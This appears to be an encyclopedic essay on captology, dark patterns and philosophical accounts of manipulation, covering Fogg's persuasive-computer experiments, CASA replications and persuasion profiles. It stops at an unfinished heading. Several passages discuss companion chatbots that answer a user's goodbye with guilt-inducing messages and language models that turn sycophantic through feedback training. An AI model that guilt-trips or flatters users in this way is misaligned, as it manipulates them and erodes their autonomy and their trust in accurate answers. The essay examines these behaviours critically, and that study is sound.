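# Captology, Dark Patterns and the Study of Manipulation by AI Systems

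## Persuasion, manipulation and deception defined

Captology is the study of computers as persuasive technologies, meaning interactive products designed to change users' attitudes or behaviour. The Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg named the field in the 1990s. In 2010 designers began collecting examples of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or pressure users into choices they might not otherwise make. Regulators later acted against some of these designs. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, began studying manipulation separately, as something a trained model might do whether or not anyone had planned it. These groups do not always mean the same things by "persuasion", "manipulation" and "deception".

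A subscription website that hides its cancel button several menus deep, in grey type, is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) mention similar obstacles, such as companies that let customers delete an account only from a desktop browser, but they study a different one. Some companion chatbots, which are programs that offer conversation as a friend, partner or confidant, respond to "goodbye" with guilt-inducing messages such as "You're leaving already?"

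Both the button and the chatbot's reply delay a person who has decided to leave, and both can make money for a company that earns more from customers who stay. But a designer placed the button on a page that is the same for every visitor, and the trick depends on people failing to notice something. The reply is in plain view and works on the user's feelings about a relationship, and perhaps nobody wrote it. Philosophers have defined "manipulation" in several ways, and whether it covers both cases depends on the definition.

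### Kinds of influence

"Persuasion" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the broad sense, in which persuasion is any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is a harmful kind of persuasion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reserves "persuasion" for rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. A chatbot that an experiment finds "persuasive" in the broad sense may not have given anyone a good reason.

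Susser and colleagues illustrate the terms related to manipulation with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She uses rational persuasion if she points out that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts should bring more commissions. She can also offer overtime pay, which changes the staff's options, but she does so openly and they can still refuse. If she threatens them with a gun, she coerces them, because coercion leaves only one acceptable option. A coerced person knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why they obeyed. If she threatens to fire people when she has no authority to do so, she deceives them, because deception means causing someone to hold false beliefs.

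Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler coined the term "nudge" for a change in how options are arranged and presented (the "choice architecture") that shifts behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing what the options cost. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level while still selling cake at the same price. Defenders of nudges often point out that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview.

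### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects a decision without the target's awareness, or undermines the assumptions the target would ordinarily rely on to notice the influence. The second condition is important because nobody can trace every cause of a decision. For example, smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet understand roughly why it is there. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated by the same warnings.

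The hidden-influence definition separates manipulation from bad results. In one hypothetical case, a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends openly put the finest martinis in front of her. Other friends, knowing her plans for the evening, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober. By this definition, only the second group manipulates her, even though they steer her towards the decision she herself thinks better.

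For the philosopher Robert Noggle, the fault in manipulation lies in the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological levers, each with its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the decision at hand. Desires should follow what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these ideals.

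The relevant settings are those the influencer thinks right for the target. Noggle models this on lying, in which the liar asserts what he believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. So a man who has agreed to take turns choosing restaurants, and who sulks on his friend's turn, manipulates her if he is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than he knows they deserve. If he sincerely believes that his wishes matter more than other people's, he is selfish but is not manipulating her. The technique alone does not determine whether an act is manipulative. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, to produce a sadness she thinks their plight warrants, is engaging in moral persuasion.

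Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks instead at how the influencer picks a method. His definition has two parts. A manipulator M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

(a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method m; and

(b) M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons that S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

An act is manipulative if M is indifferent to whether it shows S reasons, even if M does not want S to make a mistake. One can test for this indifference by asking whether M would have used the same method if it had shown S no reasons at all. Klenk applies the idea to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The notifications are manipulative if the designers simply wanted people to use the app more, but not if the designers chose them because they show users reasons to meditate.

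The definition is broad enough to cover a great deal of ordinary selling and a fair amount of parenting. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, so whether a given case is wrong is a further question. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a related article by Klenk, argues that the faulty-state account misses too much. One of his examples is a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Her voters believe something reasonable on good grounds, so she has not put them in a faulty state. Many readers would call her insincere but not manipulative. His examples of pressure, such as a husband who threatens to hurt himself if his wife will not eat his cooking, are harder to dismiss.

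### An open guilt trip

The philosopher Anne Barnhill gave an example that distinguishes the three accounts. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty and thinks she should feel that way. Janice cancels. Mike has concealed nothing, yet most people would say he manipulated her.

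Susser and colleagues deny that Janice's father, Mike, manipulated her with his guilt trip. If she could not resist, they argue, he coerced her. If she could have resisted but did not, she acted on bad reasons, and the decision was still her own. Coercion seems the wrong description, since Janice could have boarded the plane and faced nothing worse than an unhappy family. The second option puts Mike in the same class as a father who offers a weak argument about crime statistics, which leaves out what people object to in guilt trips.

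Klenk also objects, more generally, that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, even by luck. Whether a salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert his customer is. The definition also suggests that victims should have noticed, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. One could require only an attempt to hide the influence, but that definition would still exclude Mike, who makes no such attempt.

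Noggle's account gives a less settled answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips among the cases that such accounts handle well, because guilt trips trick people into feeling inappropriate or excessive guilt. But Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate, so by the 1996 definition he, like the sincere sulker, does not manipulate his daughter. If he privately considered the danger small, he would be manipulating her. Some philosophers avoid this result by using an objective standard to judge whether a mental state is faulty. The answer then depends on how much guilt a daughter in Janice's position should feel.

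Noggle widened his view in his 2025 "Mistake Account", which treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He counts akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as a mistake. If Janice still believes she should go and cancels only to stop feeling guilty, the pressure has induced akrasia. This account handles the case better if manipulative pressure works through akrasia, which critics doubt.

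Klenk's account gives the expected verdict most directly, because Mike wants the trip cancelled and uses what will work. But Janice's parents' fear is arguably a real reason for her to reconsider, and Mike does disclose it. The verdict then depends on why he chose his words, which an observer can only infer.

The dispute continues. Shlomo Cohen, whose book on manipulation appeared in the same year as Noggle's, denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026, with commentaries by four other philosophers in March 2027.

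The hidden cancel button is also awkward, but for a different reason. It hides an option rather than an influence. A customer who never finds it may wrongly conclude that she cannot cancel online, which can count as manipulation under both the hidden-influence and the faulty-state accounts. A customer who finds it after ten minutes knows what the company is doing, and the button works by wearing her down, much as nagging does. Klenk's definition covers both customers if the company chose the layout without considering whether it would show them a reason to stay.

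### What a language model is

It is unclear who, if anyone, chose the chatbot's words "You're leaving already?", a problem that does not arise with Mike. Current chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Given the words so far, a model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Answers also vary with the earlier conversation, the standing instructions that a company gives the model, and each new version of the model.

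Developers then adjust the model by training it on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and the developer changes the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Often a second program learns to predict the ratings, so the process can run on far more answers than people could read. This training makes chatbots more helpful and polite, but it also rewards whatever else raters like. De Freitas and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, connect this training with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

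The same guilt-inducing reply to a user's goodbye could therefore have several origins. The company may have told the model to keep people talking. Training may have rewarded such replies because users responded to them. Or the model may be reproducing how people say goodbye in the stories and messages it was trained on.

### Four questions for comparing the fields

Captology, AI safety research and the study of dark patterns can be compared by whose intention matters, whether the influence must be hidden, what counts as harm, and how researchers measure it.

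Intention is easiest to identify when a person designs the interface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which an algorithm tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones raise engagement. It may settle on a version that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does so only in a looser sense. Another approach is to look for carelessness in the system or in the people who built it. This approach seems the most useful for companion chatbots. A company that trains a model to lengthen conversations, and never checks how the model does it, shows the disregard that Klenk describes.

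It is also harder to say whether influence is hidden with a chatbot than with a button. Users can see the words meant to make them feel guilty, but they may not see the company's interest in those words. People normally take an expression of hurt as a sign that somebody is hurt, and a program that exploits this habit arguably defeats a "usually reliable" assumption in Susser and colleagues' sense. Yet users who recognise the influence may still be affected by it. Klenk imagines an expert in online marketing who recognises the targeted advertisements for baby products she sees as she nears thirty, but still starts to doubt her plans.

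Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by a manipulative method itself, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the method succeeds. The friends who posted articles about calories caused process harm without outcome harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, similarly distinguish harm to a person's economic interests from harm to her autonomy, which they consider deeper. Laws differ on whether a manipulative method is enough without a harmful outcome. Five extra minutes with a chatbot is a trivial outcome for one person, but small harms can add up across a large population.

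Philosophical definitions help least with measurement. Noggle concedes that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, one must know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Experiments cannot determine these beliefs from a transcript, so researchers measure things they can observe. Prevalence is the share of a defined set of sites, apps or conversations in which a pattern appears. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They call the latter "persuasive" efficacy because some of the people who changed their minds may have done so for good reasons.

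## Fogg's study of persuasive computers, 1993–2003

In the early 1990s B. J. Fogg, then a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford, set out to show by experiment that computers can change what people do. He named the subject "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". MIT Technology Review dates the name to 1993, but Fogg still called it "newly coined" in 1997, when he introduced it at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

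In *Captology* (1997), his announcement of the session, Fogg pointed out that people in education, advertising and health promotion had long touched on the subject, but it was no one's main concern. He had benign products in mind, such as a CD-ROM that would entice children to eat vegetables and a web agent that would persuade a retired couple to keep working on their home page when it seemed too difficult. According to the website Affective Design, Stanford awarded Fogg its Maccoby Prize in 1998 for four years of experiments, and he then founded the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab. His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) drew on nine years of this research.

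### What counts as a persuasive computer

*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) supplied some of the definitions missing from the discussion at CHI 97. It defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts", and a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change people's attitudes or behaviour. This broad definition can include both exercise monitors and slot machines.

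The word "attempt" is the most important part of Fogg's definition of persuasion, because it makes persuasion depend on intent. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because it has no intent. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, Fogg adds, the rain might qualify as a persuasive tactic. In his view, computers have no intent of their own either. They "inherit" it from the people who create, distribute or adopt them, and a computer is persuasive only if one of those people wants to change someone's attitudes or behaviour.

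Fogg named three kinds of inherited intent according to who supplies it. Endogenous intent comes from the designer or producer. The makers of the Health Hero video games, for example, wanted children to develop good health habits. Exogenous intent comes from someone who gives the technology to another person, such as a mother who buys her son a Palm Pilot, a pocket electronic organiser, hoping he will become more organised. Autogenous intent comes from the user, such as a person who buys a calorie-counting computer to change her own eating.

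Examining a device is therefore not enough to classify it. The Palm Pilot is a persuasive technology when the mother gives it with that hope, and an ordinary address book when her son buys it to store phone numbers. Fogg conceded that the categories overlap, and that people may infer intent where there is none or miss it where it exists. He advised researchers to concentrate on endogenous intent, because designers build the persuasive techniques into those products. He also advised them to measure behaviour before attitudes, because behaviour is harder to change, matters more in practice, and can be observed without relying on self-reports.

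Fogg's definition of persuasion requires only that somebody wanted the effect, so it cannot distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. Fogg left that distinction to ethics. Klenk's definition of manipulation also depends on the influencer's state of mind, but what matters is why the influencer chose a particular method.

### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg's "functional triad" classifies computers by how they influence people. They can work as tools, as media or as social actors.

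A tool makes an activity possible or easier, and can persuade by reducing the effort a behaviour takes or by making people more confident that they can manage it. Fogg's example is the Polar heart-rate monitor, which sounds an alarm when an exerciser's pulse leaves a chosen range. A medium provides an experience, often a simulation from which people learn about cause and effect. At the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, visitors to a computer exhibit called HIV Roulette made hypothetical sexual choices and saw how these affected their chances of contracting the virus.

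A computer works as a social actor when people respond to it somewhat as they would to a person or an animal. It may have a face or a voice, play a role such as coach or pet, or follow conventions such as greeting and taking turns. In the CD-ROM *5-A-Day Adventures*, a character named HB encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

One product can combine all three functions. Fogg imagined a bin that would encourage an office to recycle more paper. It would weigh the paper and calculate how many trees the recycling had saved. It could also show a picture of a tree that grows as people add paper, and thank them aloud.

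In *Captology*, a critical review of Fogg's book, Atkinson (2006) objects that every computer is a medium, since even a calculator has to display its numbers. Fogg mostly uses "medium" to mean simulation, and Atkinson would prefer the word "simulation". Atkinson also questions whether simulations persuade at all, since people who knowingly sit down at a drink-driving simulator may just be educating themselves. This objection is weaker against a definition as broad as Fogg's, which the simulator satisfies as long as its makers hoped to reduce drink-driving.

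Atkinson also rejects the term "social actor", and argues that people treat machines socially because humans have no non-social way to communicate, while the machine merely carries out its designers' intent. Fogg agrees that the intent is the designers', but his claim was that social conventions influence people even when they know they are dealing with a machine. He tested this in the laboratory.

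### Flattery, favours and teamwork

Fogg's main collaborator was Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor of communication. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places. Researchers call the claim about computers "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. Nass would take a published finding about how people treat one another, replace one of the people with a computer and run the experiment again. CASA does not imply that anyone mistakes a computer for a person. When Nass questioned participants after one study, they all insisted that they would never bother being polite to a computer.

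In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people carry out a cooperative task with a computer that gave each of them "sincere praise", "flattery" (praise unrelated to how well they had done) or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise was empty. According to Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, the experimenters told them that the computer had no procedure for evaluating their work. Even so, they felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who received generic feedback did. Their responses were similar to those of the people who received sincere praise.

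This result counts against the idea that disclosure makes influence harmless, because the experimenters had disclosed the trick in advance. It is weaker evidence that people treated the computer as a social being, since kind words on a greeting card may also cheer someone up. The study also measured feelings and opinions, which Fogg would soon rank below behaviour. The experimenters had planned the flattery, whereas the sycophancy in language models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* was not planned.

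A second experiment, reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), measured people's behaviour to test the norm that people should help those who have helped them. Fogg and Nass randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Everyone began with a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half received very useful information and half received mediocre information. Everyone could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception. They could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half worked on the computer they had already used, and half on an identical one.

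Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed with the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, and those who changed computers did 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60. Both groups had received equally good help, so a good mood or gratitude to the experimenters cannot easily explain the difference. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who changed. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation, although they do not report that these people did fewer comparisons.

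Some details of the paper are less convincing. It presents the reciprocating group as more accurate, but it compares numbers of correct answers (4.47 against 3.19), and that group had more chances to be right because it did almost twice as many comparisons. The printed t values, which measure how clearly two groups differ, are too large for the significance levels beside them, so something is probably mislabelled. The effect was also only about 44 extra seconds of colour matching, much less than the changes in diet and exercise habits that captology hoped to produce.

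Fogg and Nass suggested that designers could make users feel they owe a program something in return by changing how they describe what it already does. The program might not have to do anything new. They left it to further research to determine when this would be ethical.

In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 undergraduates rank 12 objects, including a flashlight, a loaded pistol and two quarts of vodka, by importance for surviving in a desert. Each student exchanged information about the objects with a computer and then ranked them again. The experimenters derived the computer's ranking from the student's, so that an object the student placed second always came fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments were identical for everyone.

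The experimenters told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" who would work with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a 2017 review of health programs, nevertheless attributes the effect to the colour label.

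The questionnaire produced fewer separate results than it appears to. "Desire to reach agreement", for example, counts towards both the cooperation score and the score for openness to influence. The change in rankings is better evidence, though students who expected a joint evaluation may simply have concluded that the experimenters wanted a joint answer.

### Replications and comparisons with people

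None of the three experiments included a group that worked with a human partner. The researchers instead compared their results with earlier studies of people, which can reveal a similar pattern but cannot show that the effects are equally strong. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes later experiments in which some participants were told that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer. In one, participants rated the partner as equally humorous either way, but showed more amusement and made more sociable comments if they thought it was human. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also found that people did more to build a relationship with a partner they believed was human. So even when people respond socially to computers, they often respond less strongly than they would to a person.

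Attempts to repeat the original findings have had mixed results. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tested reciprocity with 54 psychology students. A helpful computer appeared to search a large database and gave relevant advice, while an unhelpful one gave trivia about the history of the flashlight. The students did about as many colour rankings for the helpful computer as for the unhelpful one. This is a weaker test than the original because nobody changed computers between tasks. The number of rankings also varied so much between students that a study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

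Johnson and Gardner followed up the teammate experiment with a study of 60 students. Experienced computer users who had a computer on their team thought less of its information than those who worked alone, and moved their answers away from it. Johnson and Gardner interpret this as social behaviour too, citing the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. They may be right, but if both conformity and rejection support CASA, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

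The clearest failure to replicate concerns politeness. People usually rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. A founding CASA study by Nass and other colleagues (1994) found the same with computers. Heyselaar repeated the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a test and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one next door. In the original study, with about ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar tested 132 people in the Netherlands, and the average was 5.7 in both groups.

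Heyselaar attributes the difference to novelty. In the early 1990s people were not used to computers that behaved socially, and the effect may have worn off as they got used to such computers. But a study with 20 people may have exaggerated a small effect or found one by chance, and an experiment in 2022 cannot show which happened. There is also some evidence against novelty. Johnson and Gardner report a 2004 experiment in which only experienced computer users responded to flattery, perhaps because people pay less attention to a routine activity and react more automatically.

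Heyselaar acknowledges another possibility, that people may have been polite on both machines because they now assume computers share data over a network. The scores fit this explanation, since both groups came close to the "polite" group of 1994, although the two studies' samples come from different countries and generations.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is evidence against the strongest version of CASA. Reeves and Nass held that social responses to media are automatic products of human evolution, and that they had found them in every group they tested. If they were right, these responses should not disappear in thirty years. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a more modest theory, that people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines.

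The result should not be applied directly to chatbots, because the computer in the politeness study called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested a self or emotions. A companion chatbot does nearly the opposite. Still, Heyselaar expects the novelty of chatbots to wear off too, and cites a study in which people felt less intimacy towards a chatbot over three weeks. For now, the experiments of the 1990s are good evidence that social cues can influence people who know they are using a machine, but not of how often or how strongly they do. Fogg concedes in *Persuasive Technology* that no study had shown exactly how computers trigger social responses.

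### Why computers raise special ethical problems

Fogg lists six ethical concerns about persuasive technology in the 2003 book. A device's novelty can distract people from the attempt to influence them. Computers also have a good reputation, which a persuader can exploit. A program can keep repeating a request long after a salesman would have given up. Computers control how the user can reply, so someone facing a box with the buttons "Register now" and "Remind me later" can only pick one, and can't argue as they could with a salesman. Computers can affect people's emotions but are not open to emotional appeals themselves. They also cannot take responsibility for what they do.

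Persistence also appears earlier in the book, as the first advantage computers have over human persuaders. Smashing Magazine's *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (2018), a guide for designers, similarly presents the six concerns as advantages that technology has over its users. The traits that make a computer effective at persuasion often also make it hard to resist. Some of the concerns apply less well to chatbots, because users can argue with a chatbot for as long as they like and its novelty will presumably fade.

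Responsibility is the hardest of the six. In *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, written in 2005 and posted online in 2007, Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues imagine a wristwatch that congratulates a runner on the calories she has burned. If she has a heart attack while trying to reach a target pulse, it makes no sense to blame the watch. They assign most of the responsibility to the people who make a persuasive technology and the rest to those who distribute or use it. The makers of the watch should at least warn runners of the risk.

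Fogg's 1998 paper lists products he considered ethically questionable because a company gains while individuals lose money, privacy or freedom. One is a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. Another is an installation program that seems to require users to register, then dials the company and transfers their personal information. Designers would later call this a dark pattern. Fogg thought all persuasive designs should at least avoid deception and respect privacy, and that researchers had a duty to act as watchdogs. His main remedy was education, which would help people recognise when a technology was designed to persuade them. The flattery experiment gives some reason to doubt that recognising persuasion is enough.

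### Effects that nobody designed

Fogg had a practical reason to require intention. Almost every successful technology changes behaviour. Cars led millions of people to move to the suburbs, and a field that studied every such effect would have no boundaries. In his book, Fogg explicitly excluded unintended consequences from captology. Atkinson and an earlier reviewer, Robert Johnson, both consider this a serious omission, because responsible designers need to examine the actual effects of their products as well as the intended ones. Atkinson proposed the word "compusuasion" for the unintended effects, but it did not catch on.

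The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to Fogg, who told researchers in 1998 to look for unintended side effects and discussed responsibility for them in the book. Berdichevsky and colleagues go further, arguing that persuasion incidental to a design needs ethical attention, particularly because users don't expect it. They hold designers responsible for "reasonably predictable" outcomes. By this standard, the makers of a program that promotes condoms should warn users about latex allergies, but they are not to blame if a man slips while opening the packet and hits his head on a bureau.

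A chatbot that responds to "goodbye" with a guilt trip falls partly inside Fogg's definition. If the company wants longer conversations, the product has endogenous intent even if nobody wrote the message. Fogg's book distinguishes "macrosuasion", the overall persuasive purpose of a product, from "microsuasion", the smaller persuasive techniques within it. Here the company intends the overall purpose but may not have chosen the technique. If the company instead wanted only helpful answers, but training on users' ratings produced a model that flatters them, the flattery would not count as persuasion under Fogg's definition, however much it changed what people think, because nobody intended it. The test of what is reasonably predictable gives a better answer, because a developer that has seen its model flatter people in testing can predict that it will do so again.

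## Persuasive technology as a design method and its critics, 1999–2018

Fogg's laboratory experiments gave some evidence that computers can influence people, but they did not show designers what to change when users ignored a product. He offered designers a method in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). In this model, a person performs an action only if she is motivated enough, is able to do it, and receives a prompt, all at the same moment. Fogg originally called the prompt a "trigger".

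### A model of when people act

In Fogg's account, motivation comes from pleasure or pain, hope or fear, and social acceptance or rejection. Ability depends on whichever resource the person is shortest of at that moment, such as money, time or concentration. The two can compensate for each other, so people will do easy things with little motivation and hard things if they badly want to. According to CMSWire, Fogg told a 2009 conference in Denmark that heavy-handed attempts to motivate people fail or soon wear off. Making the action easier is often more promising. When MIT Technology Review asked whether he was simply systematising the obvious, he agreed and added that most people design around mistaken ideas of what changes behaviour.

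Suppose a woman pays every month for a film service she has stopped watching. A designer who wanted to help her cancel could email her two days before the next payment (prompt), mention that she has watched nothing since March (motivation) and include a link that ends the subscription in one click (ability). A designer who wanted to keep her paying would use the same three factors to discourage her from cancelling, by sending no reminder, warning her that she will lose her discounted price and letting her cancel only by telephone during office hours.

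Both designers have applied Fogg's model correctly. The model has no term for whose purpose the action serves, or for whether the woman understands what the company is doing. The telephone line is what Sunstein calls sludge, but in Fogg's model it is only a reduction in ability. The model is also hard to test, so it works better as a checklist than as a theory. If she fails to cancel, one can always conclude that her motivation was not "sufficient", unless somebody measured it beforehand.

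### Persuasive systems design

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, objected that Fogg's division of computers into tools, media and social actors does not show how to turn a persuasive principle into working software. Their model has three stages. Designers first consider seven assumptions, among them that information technology is never neutral and that persuasion should always be open. They then analyse who wants which change, the circumstances in which people will use the system, and whether to persuade directly, with arguments for people who will weigh them, or indirectly, with simple cues for people who are hurried or not very interested. Finally, they choose from 28 principles in four groups of seven.

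| Group | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary task support | Make the user's task easier | An app lists healthy choices at fast-food restaurants |
| Dialogue support | Give feedback that keeps the user going | A heart-rate monitor awards a virtual trophy for following a fitness programme |
| System credibility support | Make the system more believable | An online shop displays a certificate for secure connections |
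| Social support | Use the influence of other people | A website names the "stopper of the month" among people giving up smoking |

Unlike Fogg's behaviour model, Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's model sets moral limits. They define persuasive systems as ones that work without coercion or deception, and they want designers to reveal their bias and keep the overall goal clear at every step. They also reject Fogg's techniques of surveillance, because people often cannot choose whether anyone observes them, and conditioning, because it is often not done openly.

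The boundary is less clear than it looks. The list still includes praise and rewards for the target behaviour, and a trophy for every completed workout is hard to tell apart from conditioning. One example of social support is an app that shows smokers pictures of newborn babies with serious health problems caused by their mothers' smoking. The app does this openly, but Mike's campaign to keep Janice out of New York was open too.

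Oinas-Kukkonen has defended the requirement of openness by limiting what counts as persuasion. "If it is not transparent, it should be called something else," he says in Aalto EE's *The Desire Factory*. Researchers in the field did not always observe this limit. The preface to the proceedings of its 2014 conference excludes coercion and deception from persuasive technology, but the first paper in the volume, *Covert Persuasive Technologies* (Barral, Aranyi and colleagues, 2014), tested whether subliminal cues could steer people's choices in a virtual kitchen. The cues had a significant effect when people chose in less than a second. Such cues are not open persuasion, because people cannot consciously see them, though Barral and colleagues do discuss the ethical concerns.

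### Persuasion profiles

An online bookshop can recommend different books to different customers. It could also recommend the same book to everyone and vary the argument, telling one customer that experts admire it, another that it is a bestseller, and a third that only two copies remain. To do this, the shop needs a set of estimates of how well each technique works on a particular person. *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) calls this set a persuasion profile.

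*Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) describes a working system that adapted its messages to each customer. It used Bayesian learning, in which a program starts with a rough estimate and revises it after each observation. Suppose a shop expects 10% of customers to buy after seeing a "nearly sold out" message, and gives that estimate the weight of ten observations, one of them a purchase. If a customer then sees the message ten times and buys four times, the estimate for her becomes (1 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 25%, so the program shows her that message more often. In Kaptein's test, the adaptive system brought in more revenue than a version that did not adapt.

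A profile can come from a questionnaire or from behaviour, and *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, presents case studies of both. The difference matters ethically because someone who fills in a questionnaire at least knows that a company is measuring something about her, while a customer who only shops may never find out.

Kaptein and Eckles saw two dangers in persuasion profiles. First, a profile is not tied to one purpose, so one that a company builds while selling books might also work for loans or political donations. Second, systems that use profiles can adapt to a person without disclosing it, and they generally work less well if they do disclose it. Persuasion profiles therefore conflict directly with the principle that persuasion should be open. Researchers later tested similar personalisation with language models, which can write a new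 argument for each person.

### Do the methods work?

Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen (2014), in *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?*, searched the scholarly database Scopus for "persuasive technology" and "captology". Of the 444 results, 89 papers containing 95 empirical studies met their criteria. Hamari and colleagues classified 52 studies as positive and 36 as partly positive, meaning that only some of the elements tested had good results. The other seven had negative results, no effect or no clear result. Two of Kaptein's experiments with adaptive messages were partly positive and a third was among those seven, so the revenue result is not typical of his work.

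Hamari and colleagues concluded that persuasive technologies do seem to persuade, but they also listed seven weaknesses in the research:

- Samples were often small, with a median of 26 people.
- Many studies did not use validated scales to measure experiences and attitudes.
- Some experiments had no control group and relied on users' own evaluations.
- Researchers often tested a whole system, so nobody could tell which feature had worked.
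- Many papers gave only descriptive statistics when they could have tested relationships between variables.
- Most experiments were very short, so novelty may have affected the results.
- Reports of the results were often unclear.

The first weakness makes the high success rate suspicious. A study that divides 26 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Few interventions to change diet or exercise are that powerful. Small studies of moderately effective products should therefore fail often, yet 93% of these were at least partly positive. Some were qualitative and did not test for a difference, but publication bias, which Hamari and colleagues acknowledge as a possibility, probably explains part of the result. Counting positive studies also does not show how large the effects were.

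The review is even less informative about persuading people to do things they do not want to do, such as keeping a subscription they are trying to cancel. Nearly half of the studies concerned health or exercise, and another fifth environmental behaviour such as saving energy. Hamari and colleagues noticed that the technologies mostly helped with activities that people were already willing to take up but found hard to start or continue. Only six studies had a commercial purpose, and two of those had fully positive results. *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, a later systematic review, still describes the findings on persuasive technologies as divergent.

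### The Facebook class

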